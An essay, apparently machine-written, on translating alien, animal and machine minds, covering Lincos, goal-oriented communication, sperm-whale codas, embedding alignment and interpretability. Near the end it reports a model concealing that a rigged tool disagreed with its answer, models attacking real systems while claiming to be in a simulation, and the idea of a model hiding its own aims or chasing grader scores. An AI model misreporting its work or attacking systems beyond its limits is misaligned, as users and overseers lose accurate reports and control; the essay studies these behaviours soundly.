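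Freudenthal assumed that the receivers would resemble humans mentally, though not physically, and did not claim that his lessons would work for every mind. According to Bassi, the receivers must have a similar grasp of numbers, interpret a longer pause as a stronger break, and have a language of their own that handles context and implication much as ours do. To follow the conversations, they must also treat invented characters as though they were really speaking, as people do at the theatre. Even with these assumptions, Freudenthal needed several hundred pages to teach about two hundred words beyond mathematics and logic.

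### Whether aliens would have our science

The fourth part of Lincos introduces physics. The sender defines the distance between two speakers by the time a message takes to travel between them, and later states Newton's law of gravitation. Freudenthal expects the receiver to work out our unit of mass by comparing this law with "the law of his own Newton". The astronomer Carl Sagan likewise thought we could converse with aliens because mathematics and the laws of physics are the same for everyone.

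The philosopher Nicholas Rescher called this the one-world, one-science argument and rejected it. In *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science*, he describes science as the joint product of nature and the beings who investigate it. Aliens would investigate the same world, but their science would probably differ from ours in its formulation, subjects and concepts. Both sciences could be entirely true and might still have very little in common. For example, intelligent creatures in a dark ocean under ice might know a great deal about currents and chemical traces but have no astronomy.

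Rescher, in *Extraterrestrial Science*, also denies that intelligent beings are bound to develop natural science, and thinks we should presume that the science of remote aliens would be beyond our intellectual reach. The second claim doesn't follow just because their science covers different subjects, since people who have never wondered about currents under ice can still learn about them from a willing teacher. Rescher needs the stronger claim that we couldn't grasp the aliens' concepts, and that depends on how far their bodies and ways of life shape those concepts.

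His argument seems weakest for beings who use radio, because it is hard to see how they could build a transmitter without knowing something about electricity. But technology isn't always a sign of science. Literary Hub's *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?* notes that the ancient Egyptians built the pyramids through practice, accident and cultural memory, without physics as we understand it. It is harder to imagine anyone discovering radio this way, since humans can't see or feel radio waves. A species that could sense and produce them with its own body, as electric eels produce electricity, might communicate by radio without understanding the physics, just as humans can shout without understanding the physics of sound.

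Arithmetic is a harder case for Rescher, though not an impossible one. The mathematician Michael Atiyah imagined an intelligent jellyfish alone deep in the Pacific. It felt only movement, temperature and pressure, so it had nothing to count. Minsky would probably answer that to learn from changes, even a jellyfish has to treat some of them as repeats of the same change, and that it could then count the repeats. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the jellyfish would ever need to count.

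Pasha (2025), in *A Philosophical Approach to CETI* (communication with extraterrestrial intelligence), objects to the assumptions behind interstellar messages in general. He compares two collections of research, from 1974 and 2024, and finds that most contributors to both expected aliens to have technology like ours. He argues that they were generalising from humans, the only example we have, and makes the same complaint about Lincos. He also rejects the idea that communication is the transmission of information, because he thinks that "information" in this sense presupposes a human kind of meaning. He would instead base communication on the parts of their surrounding worlds that two organisms share.

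The objection about a single case is sound against anyone who claims that all intelligent aliens must resemble us. But astronomers who listen for radio signals need only suppose that some aliens use radio, since those are the only ones they could hear. Freudenthal could likewise say that Lincos is for whoever can understand it. If nobody can, the message will fail, but its design won't have depended on a false generalisation. Pasha's criticism does apply to anyone who concludes from a long silence that there are no intelligent aliens, because a sky without radio signals could still contain many.

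### Succeeding without a common language

The computer scientists Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, criticised Lincos for a different reason. Freudenthal assumes that enough examples will make a meaning obvious, but he has no general way to say how many are enough. Juba and Sudan proposed starting with what someone wants from a conversation. If she can tell whether she is getting it, she can discard interpretations that don't work.

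In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (2011), Goldreich, Juba and Sudan turned this idea into a general mathematical theory. A user needs help from a server, which may be a person or a machine, to achieve a goal. Both can affect the world, and an imaginary referee watches it and decides whether the user has achieved her goal. The user doesn't know which of many possible servers she is dealing with or what language it uses. One of their examples is a computer that has to print a document without knowing which format the printer accepts.

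Stated informally, their main result is that one strategy will achieve the goal with every server in the class if these conditions hold:

1. Each server is helpful. This means that some way of talking to it would achieve the goal, whatever anyone has said to it before.
2. The user can list the possible ways of talking.
3. The user has a test of progress that is safe, so that if she is failing, the test eventually shows it.
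4. The test is also viable, which means that for each server there is a successful way of talking that doesn't keep setting off false alarms.

The strategy is to try one way of talking until the test shows a failure, then move to the next. For an ongoing goal, such as printing documents every day, success means that the failures eventually stop. Goldreich and colleagues proved that when the user has to achieve a goal once and know that she has achieved it, no such strategy can exist without a test of this kind.

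Suppose an astronaut takes shelter in an abandoned alien station and wants to start its heater. She knows that starting it takes three steps and that each of three tones triggers a different step, but not which tone triggers which. There are six possible matchings, or dictionaries. If she needs ten minutes to try one and check a thermometer, she will have heat within an hour. A thermometer stuck at a comfortable temperature would not be safe, because she would stop at a wrong dictionary. One whose reading kept falling even in a warm room would not be viable, because she would reject the right dictionary. If a wrong tone could destroy the heater, the first condition would fail, because she might lose the heater before finding the right dictionary.

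With ten steps and ten tones, there are 3,628,800 possible dictionaries, and trying them all would take about 69 years because she has to test a whole dictionary at once. If she could hear a valve open or a pump start, she could play nine of the tones once each, work out the tenth by elimination, and finish the dictionary in an hour and a half. The time needed depends heavily on whether she gets feedback on parts of a message or only on the whole. For a sender a hundred light years away, even nine questions and answers would take 1,800 years.

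Goldreich and colleagues proved that a large number of failures is sometimes unavoidable. In their example, each server ignores every message that doesn't begin with the right password. A wrong password gives no hint of the right one, so the user can only keep guessing, and the number of failures she must expect grows exponentially with the password's length. The researchers conjecture that for some more natural classes of servers, the number of failures grows only with the logarithm of the right strategy's place in the list. For the ten tones, that would mean about 22 failures instead of 3.6 million.

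They also point out that the user should put the most likely candidates first. Minsky's sparseness principle could help with this, even if it isn't strictly true. If simple ideas tend to occur to every mind, an interpreter who starts with the simplest dictionaries will usually finish sooner; otherwise she loses only time.

The astronaut needs a thermometer because her goal is in the physical world, but in mathematics the test can be a calculation. Suppose a human, Bob, wants to find two whole numbers greater than one whose product is 8,051, and asks an extraterrestrial, Alice, who is good at such problems. He can try different ways of asking the question and interpreting the reply until he gets 83 and 97, which he can check by multiplying. One success might be luck, but twenty with different numbers would not be. With much larger numbers, Bob might be unable to find the factors himself but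 could still check them easily. Alice and Bob don't need similar bodies or shared surroundings for this.

Juba and Sudan showed that if Alice is helpful and powerful enough, Bob can settle any question in PSPACE, the large class of yes-or-no questions that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. He questions Alice in a way that would very probably expose a wrong answer, whether she was lying or he had misinterpreted her. They also proved that Bob can't go beyond this class if Alice might be using any efficient recoding of her language, because for every method he could adopt, some helpful Alice would mislead him.

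The result concerns coordination, and Juba and Sudan are careful not to claim that Bob has learned Alice's language. Bob may know only how to get factors from her. He doesn't need to know why she answers or share a goal with her, as long as she is willing to help. Goldreich and colleagues note the resemblance to Wittgenstein's builder, who calls "slab" and gets a slab from his assistant. They identify the meaning of an exchange with what it achieves. On that view, Bob understands Alice as well as his goal requires, but he would need other goals to find out what else she could tell him.

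Some misunderstandings would survive any amount of successful conversation. Juba and Sudan imagine that Alice takes "left" to mean right, "clockwise" to mean anticlockwise, and so on for every such pair. Unless she and Bob find a test that distinguishes the two meanings, everything they say will make sense to each other. They could talk for years before a task such as docking two spacecraft exposed the error. Minsky's argument that sparseness protects us from hidden misunderstandings doesn't cover this case. He thought that one of two outwardly indistinguishable meanings would usually be much more complicated, so both speakers would learn the simpler one, but a mirror image is exactly as complicated as the original. Juba and Sudan conclude that we must count an exchange as successful if nobody could tell it from a success.

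## Translating from patterns alone

If each sign in a system has a unique pattern of relations to the others, we might be able to translate between two systems by matching these patterns, without a dictionary, a reply or anything that both sides can point at. Most words have such a pattern. No other word is connected to "soup", "sea" and "wound" in quite the way that "salt" is. But "left" and "right" have matching relations to all the other words, so an extraterrestrial could mix them up for years.

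### Matching signs by the company they keep

Words with similar meanings tend to appear near similar words. "Tea" and "coffee" both turn up near "cup" and "milk", while "gravel" rarely does. A program can count these neighbours in a large body of text and give each word a position, a list of numbers called an embedding, so that words with similar neighbours lie close together. The program does the same for a second language, then looks for a simple transformation, such as a rotation, that lays one set of points over the other. If "tea" lands next to a Finnish word, that word is the proposed translation.

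The results vary with the languages. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews a method that finds an alignment even between languages as dissimilar as English and Finnish. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) had less success with Korean and English. Accuracy on the 42 test words was generally low, even though the researchers had 167 known Korean–English pairs to learn from. Rotation often lowers accuracy when two languages have very different structures.

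Programs that translate whole sentences can check themselves with a round trip, translating a sentence and then translating the result back. But a program that copied every sentence unchanged would pass this test perfectly. *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2026) describes another failure, in which a program that starts with little ability in the two languages and trains on round trips alone can end up producing the same output whatever the input.

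*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) includes an example small enough to work through by hand. A reader who knows no Welsh has four English sentences and three Welsh ones.

| English | Welsh |
|---|---|
| sharks eat salmon | bwytaodd siarc siarc |
| salmon eat herring | bwytaodd eog bennog |
| sharks eat sharks | bwytaodd siarc eog |
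| herring eat mysidacea (small crustaceans) | |

"Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" appears twice in one sentence, so it should be the shark. "Eog" is then salmon, the other thing that sharks eat, and "bennog" is herring. There are 24 ways to match the three Welsh animals with three of the four English ones, and two possible orders for eater and eaten. Only one of the 48 combinations turns every Welsh sentence into a sentence on the English list. That translation is roughly right, though "bwytaodd" means "ate", which can't be worked out from these sentences alone.

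Now suppose that the only English sentences are "seals eat salmon" and "seals eat herring", and that there are two Welsh sentences of the same form. The word for seals is easy to find, but either of the two fish words could mean salmon, and both mappings fit perfectly. A million more sentences wouldn't help if people said exactly the same things about salmon as about herring. One sentence in each language meaning "salmon eat herring" would show which is which. Quine's rival translation manuals would be a similar problem on the scale of a whole language.

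### A theory with whales in mind

Goldwasser and her co-authors work with Project CETI, a non-profit that is trying to understand sperm whales. They wanted to know whether translation is possible without paired examples when the two sides talk about different things. Programs can translate between English and French from unpaired texts partly because people write about similar subjects in both. The researchers note that whales do not talk about some of our subjects, such as smartphones.

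They define a correct translation as the one a mermaid would give if she were fluent in both English and the whales' language. If English had no words for a message, she might write "(something about echolocation)". The definition assumes that there is a right answer, so the theory can't show that whales say anything translatable. It makes three further assumptions:

1. Someone can write down the whales' sounds as text.
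2. The correct translator is among the candidates that the program considers. In the main version of the theory, it also never gives two different messages the same translation.
3. The program has a prior, which is a measure of how plausible each English text is as something a whale might say. The prior never gives a correct translation a probability of zero.

The program then chooses the candidate whose translations are most plausible as a whole. A language model could provide the measure of plausibility, because its probabilities reflect facts about the world as well as grammar. GPT-3 assigned "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father".

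Such a prior can also expose a mistake that sounds fine at first. GPT-3 gave about the same probability to an opening in which the speaker had returned from the reef and one in which the speaker had returned from the ocean basin. When both texts went on to mention many sea turtles at the reef, the first became about 10,000 times as likely as the second. A translator that wrote "basin" throughout would be consistent, but its text would still be about 1,000 times less likely than the correct one, presumably because turtles don't gather in deep basins. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that, over enough messages, a bad translator would produce text this improbable.

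They proved results for two simplified kinds of language. The first resembles the Welsh example, with a network of items and links such as "sharks eat salmon". Let *n* be the number of items in the English network, *r* the number the whales talk about, *d* the average number of links per item, *m* the number of recorded messages, and α the agreement between the two networks, from 0 to 1. Apart from a constant factor, the error is very probably no greater than

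log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) √(*r* log *n* / *m*).

The second term shrinks as researchers collect more recordings, but the first doesn't, because some ambiguities may remain however much the whales say. If α halves, each item needs four times as many links to keep the first term the same. A more complex language is easier to translate in this model because an item with many links is less likely to be mistaken for another. The researchers confirmed the pattern on artificial languages in which a program had to match nine items with nine from a set of ten.

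In the second model, the whales' language can have any structure, but the laws of nature rule out some texts in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". The program rejects any translator that produces such nonsense. This works only if the translator is simple compared with the language. Suppose that researchers have 8,719 messages, that nature rules out half of all texts, and that the whales' language is much larger than the sample. The theorem's exact formula then guarantees an error below 10 per cent only if the program has no more than about 2⁹⁵ translators to choose from. There are more than 2⁹⁷ ways to match just 28 signs with 28 words, which already exceeds that limit. The guarantee is cautious, and translation might succeed with less data, but it gives an idea of how much may be needed.

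The theory may be too optimistic about ambiguity, because its networks and its nonsense are random. Large random networks seldom contain two items that could be swapped without changing the pattern, but real languages have such pairs built in, like "left" and "right". The theory also relies heavily on its prior, which is a version of Davidson's charity: the assumption that whales mostly say what we would expect them to say. Even if the clicks carried no messages, the program would still return the most plausible English it could find. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that millions of fluent, mutually consistent translations would be a good sign, which seems right, but no one has enough recordings to try it.

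### Whales, dolphins and birds

Researchers have to identify the signs sperm whales use before they can match them with words. The whales exchange codas, which are short groups of clicks. Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, analysed 8,719 codas from one clan in the eastern Caribbean and found four features that combine freely: rhythm, tempo, the gradual stretching or shortening a whale can make during an exchange, and an occasional extra click.

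The clicks also differ in sound. *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,214 codas and found two main types. Below 10 kilohertz, one type has a single resonant frequency, at about 5,800 hertz, and the other has two, at about 3,800 and 6,600 hertz. The researchers call these types "a" and "i" after human vowels, which also differ in their resonances. All the clicks in a coda are usually of one type, which suggests that the whale controls which type it makes. According to ScienceAlert's *Scientists Found Human Speech-Like Patterns in Sperm Whale Clicks*, the team's later study of 3,948 codas from 15 whales found that a-codas last longer than i-codas, that i-codas have a short and a long form, and that neighbouring sounds can influence each other.

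None of this shows what a coda means. Beguš and colleagues write that nobody has yet established that codas refer to anything, and that the vowel-like patterns may do something other than carry meaning. Codas do carry social information, since whales use different types to signal their clan.

It is also unclear which differences a translator should count. Two codas with the same rhythm but different vowels may be two words, or one word in two accents. *Rhythm of the Deep* (Sinha and Chavan, 2026) studied 1,952 codas and found that the sound of the clicks helps predict the form of the whole coda beyond what timing predicts, and that earlier codas help predict later ones. A method based on which signals occur together needs regularities of this kind. But it can be hard to settle on the units. *Bidirectional Interactions With Humpback Whale Singer Using Concrete Sound Elements* points out that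 even trained experts divide humpback song differently.

Sperm whale codas may not follow one another as remarks in a conversation do, either. Cordivari (2026), in *Calibrating exchange-level claims about sperm whale codas against surrogates*, reanalysed the public data from the 2024 study. Neighbouring codas overlapped in 25.4 per cent of cases, against about 16 per cent when he shifted the timing of the whales' calls. One whale followed another within two seconds, without overlapping, in 13.6 per cent of cases, against 23.4 per cent expected by chance. This is a preprint by a single author, and the result depends on how far apart the whales were. But if it holds, the whales are more like a choir than two people taking turns, and a program that treats each coda as a reply to the last will learn the wrong relations between them.

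Some patterns can exist without meaning anything. Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphins space their pops evenly within trains, and the trains evenly within longer sequences, according to *Cetaceans are the next frontier for vocal rhythm research*. A drummer can produce a similar pattern without communicating a message.

Playback is a better test of meaning, because researchers can broadcast a signal and see what the animals do. In 2013, Stephanie King and Vincent Janik played wild bottlenose dolphins artificial copies of individuals' distinctive whistles. Dolphins tended to call back when they heard a copy of their own whistle, which suggests that it works rather like a name. Toshitaka Suzuki and his colleagues found that the order of calls matters to Japanese tits, and not only to the people analysing the calls. These small birds use one call when there is danger and another to bring companions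 closer. They looked around and approached when they heard the two calls in the usual order, but did so much less when the order was reversed.

Julie Elie and her colleagues reported in 2025 on zebra finches that had learned to tell their species' calls apart for food rewards. The birds mixed up calls that have similar uses more often than similarity in sound alone would predict. These errors are especially useful for matching because they show which calls the birds themselves treat as similar.

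Researchers have no comparable result for the meaning of a sperm-whale coda. The closest they have is a link between codas and the circumstances in which whales make them. Margherita Bassi (2026) reports in *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near* that several whales in the eastern Caribbean shortened the gaps between their clicks and used one coda pattern more than another when vessels were near. The change could be a comment on the ship, a call to stay together, or a way of being heard over the engine.

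### Whether machines converge

With artificial systems, researchers can collect as many signs as they like and check whether a match is correct. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting many numerical connections) converge on the same representation of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's view that the things we perceive are shadows of a single set of ideal forms.

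Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten images that a vision model places nearest to it, and for its caption, the ten captions that a language model places nearest. They then counted how many of those ten captions belonged to the ten images. By chance, about 1 per cent would match. They found more overlap than that, and the overlap rose with the ability of the language model.

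Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some ways of measuring similarity favour large models. A model that uses more numbers for each item can look similar to another by chance. A model with more layers gives researchers more chances to find a good match, and they usually report the best one. To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the pairs of images and captions many times and measured how much similarity remained when the images and captions no longer matched.

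Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for the overlap between neighbours. They therefore proposed an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in which networks converge on which things are near each other but not on the distances between them.

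Even the agreement about neighbours may be fairly coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with one vision model and one language model. Their lists of ten nearest neighbours shared 13.5 per cent of their items when there were 1,024 items to choose from, but 0.8 per cent when there were 15 million. In a small collection, both models may pick the same car because there is no closer match. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model can find a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently, and they compare this to the overlapping surrounding worlds of different animals.

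This doesn't refute the Platonic hypothesis. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that an item's ten nearest neighbors are much closer to it in a larger collection, so the same test requires finer agreement. They also argue that the correction for large models can remove a real trend when researchers report only the best-matching layers. They regard overall convergence as an open question.

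### Translating between embeddings

Two models can be similar without anyone being able to find the mapping between them. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried to find it without any paired examples. They used encoders, programs that turn a passage of text into an embedding. For each pair of encoders, they took a million passages for one and a different million for the other. They then trained a translator to meet three main demands:

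1. A second program, which tries to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should fail.
2. An embedding translated there and back should return to where it started.
3. Passages should keep the same relations of near and far after translation.

The researchers tested the translator by giving it the embedding of a new passage and checking whether the result was closer to the other encoder's embedding of that passage than to any of 8,191 others. A random guess would be right once in 8,192 tries. For encoders built on different underlying models, the translator was right 82 to 100 per cent of the time. All three demands seem to matter, because for one pair of encoders success fell from 91 per cent to zero when the researchers dropped either the second or the third, or weakened the first.

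The translator did less well on unfamiliar material. On hospital records, its success ranged from 1 to 100 per cent, depending on the pair of encoders. With CLIP, an encoder trained on images as well as text, it ranged from zero to 72 per cent. The translator also did worse with less data. When Jha and colleagues gave it only 50,000 passages from one of the encoders, it was right 81 per cent of the time, but with 10,000 this fell to 1 per cent. The 2024 whale study had even fewer samples, 8,719 codas, and a coda is much shorter than a passage of English.

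*DuoJEPA* (2026) suggests that much of the similarity between pictures and text comes from training two encoders together. After joint training, a rotation from one encoder's embeddings to the other's found the right partner about 70 per cent of the time. It did far worse when the encoders were trained separately, though still well above the 0.25 per cent expected by chance.

### A common source

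The encoders that Jha and colleagues matched so well were all trained on text written by people. They may match because they captured the structure of what the text describes, or only because they were trained on similar human writing. Vision models are only slightly more independent of human influence, because people decided what to photograph and which pictures to put online.

Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that reality forces all capable minds into similar representations. Suppose also that two language models would agree 95 per cent of the time if it does, and 90 per cent of the time if it doesn't, because they learned from the same people. Seeing them agree should then raise our confidence that reality forces this similarity to only about 51 per cent. If we keep the 95 per cent figure for two minds with separate origins, but assume they would agree just 10 per cent of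 the time without such a force, seeing them agree should raise our confidence to about 90 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a match between two language models tells us little about extraterrestrials. A match with a system that had learned only from a bat's echoes would tell us more. Minsky's sparseness argument gives some reason to expect agreement with such a system too, at least about simple things.

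A learner may also fail to use a match that exists. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers gave a language model two copies of English with separate vocabularies, so the relations among words were the same in both. The model still failed to carry knowledge from one copy to the other.

Even a correct mapping may not give us the meaning. Jha and colleagues used theirs to recover information about company emails from embeddings alone, for as many as 80 per cent of the emails with some pairs of encoders. They could do this because one of their encoders accepted English. Without it, they would have been like someone who uses a manual to turn Turkish into Finnish and understands neither. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Xeno-Interpretability* that two machines could likewise agree on a distinction that no human concept captures.

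With whales, one side of the mapping would be English, so the difficulty would be knowing whether the mapping was correct. Goldwasser and colleagues worry that two beings could converse through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. Linking a few messages to the circumstances in which they are used could rule out many faulty translations, just as one sentence separated the salmon from the herring. If a program translated the coda pattern that whales favour near ships as "stay close", researchers could play the pattern when no ship was nearby and see whether the whales drew together.

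## What language models share with the people they talk to

A language model uses our words, but its replies can be in perfect English and still mislead us about what produced them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. A user asked it to do some arithmetic with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement, so the user would naturally have assumed that 491 came from the tool. Evidence from inside the model suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that its own answer influenced the reply more than the tool's did.

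A tired clerk might do the same, so this isn't inhuman. A stranger case comes from Anthropic's security tests, which should have had no connection to the internet. Because of a mistake in the set-up, some models reached real computer systems and attacked them. One of these models, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it wasn't. Pierucci and colleagues report that making the truth clearer to the model didn't reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic then warned against inferring what a model believes from its written reasoning alone.

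On Davidson's account, an interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true. We can read everything a language model writes and still not know whether it holds any of it true. Cappelen and Dever allow that a machine could use our words to express contents of its own. So we can't tell from the shared vocabulary alone how much else the model has in common with us.

### Four meanings of "alien"

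People who call artificial systems alien may mean that the systems' abilities are unlike ours. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI describes advanced AI as an "alien mind" because it comes from a process very different from biological thought, and because it can surpass humans at some tasks while differing from them at others. A chess program is alien in this sense, but we still understand what it is doing when it wins.

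Others mean that a system might have alien goals. Suppose a program running a warehouse did everything it could to keep one particular shelf empty. We might never find out why, but we could describe the goal in five words and plan around it.

A system might also have ideas that humans are unlikely to reach. Pierucci and colleagues mention research that uses AI to look for scientific proposals that make sense but that existing research communities probably wouldn't have come up with. Once somebody writes such a proposal down, scientists can test it like any other.

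Finally, a system might draw distinctions that humans have no adequate concept for, and only this would prevent translation. Strange abilities and goals can make a system hard to predict or work with, but we could still describe in English what it was doing.

### The character and whatever produces it

The Assistant that people meet in a chat may be something like a character in a story. In *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), Anthropic researchers propose that a language model first learns from its training text to simulate many characters. Further training (post-training) then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, the Assistant has a lot in common with us, because the model learned its characters from human writing.

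It is less clear what produces the character. Marks and colleagues contrast two extreme pictures. In one, the model is like an operating system running a simulation, and its only purpose is to work out what the Assistant would probably do. In the other, the model is a "masked shoggoth", named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. It has its own aims and plays the Assistant only to serve them.

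What we learn from a conversation depends heavily on which picture is right. When a doctor in a play refuses to operate, the audience can follow the doctor's reasons without learning anything about why the actor took the part. If the shoggoth picture is right, we are like that audience, and we never hear the actor's reasons, which matter most. If the operating-system picture is right, there is no actor, and the only reasons are the character's.

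Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is some evidence that the character is present in the model's internal processing as well as its output. That fits the operating-system picture, but it doesn't rule out the shoggoth, since an actor also has to keep track of what the character feels. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to find choices that neither the character nor the demands of plausible text could explain. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their proposal accounts for what assistants do. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a summary of their post, leaves open whether post-training also gives a model goals beyond producing plausible text.

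A hidden agent could still have goals that translate into human terms. It might want something ordinary, such as a high score from whoever grades its answers, and not mention it.

### Distinctions without a human name

In September 2026, Pierucci and colleagues proposed looking for xeno-representations, which are distinctions that a model represents and uses but that people cannot adequately relate to their own concepts. The definition does not guarantee that a given model has any.

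A pattern inside a model counts as a representation only if it varies reliably with some regularity in what the model is processing and affects what the model then does. Researchers can establish both without knowing what the pattern means. Similarly, after Jocelyn Bell Burnell noticed a source of very regular radio pulses in 1967, she and her colleagues could locate it in the sky and predict its next pulse before anyone knew that it was a spinning neutron star. Pierucci and colleagues call the first kind of knowledge designation and the second interpretation.

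In one example, Pierucci and colleagues ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. We have no answer, though we can easily name something between love and hate, such as indifference. Inside a model, both ideas correspond to lists of numbers, and two such lists always have a midpoint. If love were (2, 6) and the theorem (8, 0), the midpoint would be (5, 3). This doesn't mean much by itself. Two friends' telephone numbers also have an average, but it probably isn't anyone's number. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and say the midpoint would matter only if the model did something systematic with it.

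They also argue that researchers who look inside models keep finding familiar things, such as refusal, sentiment or the names of places, because most methods start with a human label and search for a pattern that matches it. A search of this kind can find only concepts that people already have labels for. This explanation is reasonable and removes evidence against xeno-representations, but it gives no evidence that they exist.

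### What the cardinality argument shows

Pierucci and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical argument about cardinality, the size of sets. In steps, it is this:

1. At any moment, the internal state of a network is a list of numbers. We can treat any property of these states as a set, namely the set of all the states that have it.
2. A description is a finite string of symbols. One could put all possible descriptions in order and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
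3. If the network has infinitely many possible states, there are too many sets of states to number in this way. This follows from a theorem of Georg Cantor's, that every set has more subsets than members.
4. So some properties of the network's states have no finite description.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have only finitely many states. Pierucci and colleagues say that the problem then becomes how long the descriptions must be. A network with ten on/off switches has 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of states, which is more than 10³⁰⁸. An alphabet of 30 characters gives fewer than 10¹⁴⁸ strings of up to 100 characters, so nearly all the sets need a longer description.

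The argument is sound, but having this many possible sets doesn't mean that a system represents anything. Ten coins on a table also have 1,024 arrangements and the same enormous number of sets of arrangements. The argument also applies to the human brain, so it can't show that machines are stranger than we are. Pierucci and colleagues claim only that it shows there is room for xeno-representations. They say that most of these sets are arbitrary, and that only experiments can show which ones a trained model uses.

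The cardinality argument may not concern the right kind of distinction. Any distinction that a real network draws has at least one finite description, because an engineer could copy out the whole program with its settings and add "the inputs for which this number is greater than three". That description might be very long without showing what the inputs have in common. The argument is only about what finite strings can describe, which is a separate question from what people can grasp.

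### How researchers could find one

Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for patterns that meet three conditions:

1. Researchers can find the pattern again across a defined range of texts.
2. Changing the pattern changes what the model computes or does, in a specific and repeatable way.
3. Attempts to say what the pattern means give weak or conflicting answers, although the pattern itself stays the same.

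Suppose that a pattern becomes active when the model reads about a deceptive promise, a piece of music that seems about to end but doesn't, and an exception that changes how a court reads a rule. (This is adapted from one of their hypothetical examples.) Researchers would strengthen the pattern and compare the effect with that of strengthening a random pattern by the same amount. They would repeat the test on new texts, in case the first result was a coincidence they had found by searching. If the effect was real, they would ask what the cases had in common. "An expectation that turns out wrong" is a fair first guess, but the pattern might become active for only some wrong expectations, of a kind that nobody has a word for.

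The first two conditions are clear enough to test. The third is harder to apply, because a failure to interpret something may have more to do with the interpreters than with the thing itself. Bell Burnell's pulses would have met a similar condition for a few months. At most, the tests could show that nobody has yet found a concept that fits, not that humans can't form one.

Pierucci and colleagues haven't reported a candidate. They invent names for several possible patterns, such as the "echoid", which would make distant words more likely to share a feature of their spelling. They point out that anyone could understand an echoid once it had been found. The "xenofold", at the other end of their list, would spread across many parts of a network, and researchers could identify it only by its internal relations and effects. There is no evidence yet that any model contains one.

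### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

People can lack a concept and still be able to learn it. The best evidence that they can learn one from an artificial system comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program's internal states and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

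Schut and colleagues represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal states, and chose chess positions in which that concept was especially prominent. They kept concepts that another program could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games. Four grandmasters tried to find the best move in some of the positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried positions they hadn't seen. All of them improved. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode chess knowledge that humans didn't have, but that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

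The experiment had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. A more important limitation is that the researchers discarded any concept that another program failed to learn. That program might have failed to learn concepts that no human could learn, in which case the grandmasters would never have seen them. So the experiment shows that humans can learn some of what AlphaZero discovered, but it can't show that they can learn all of it.

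The players may also have learned to find the right moves without acquiring quite the same concept as AlphaZero. They also started with a lot in common with it, including the board, the pieces and the definition of winning. This is still better evidence than agreement between two language models, because AlphaZero didn't learn its concepts from people.

### Unspoken words

Language models learned from us, and recent work suggests that some of our words play a part in their processing even when those words don't appear in the output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find the internal patterns that make a model ready to produce particular words. For each word, they calculated which change in the model's internal state would make it more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. They averaged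 the effect over a thousand texts to find a general readiness to produce the word, such as a readiness to mention spiders if the subject comes up.

Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the collection of states built from a few of these patterns, usually no more than 25 at a time. The J stands for Jacobian, the mathematical term for a table of such effects.

In one experiment, researchers asked a model to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, but the spider pattern became active partway through the processing. When they replaced it with the ant pattern, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They did the same with 50 questions that required an unstated step. The answer changed to match the new step 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5.

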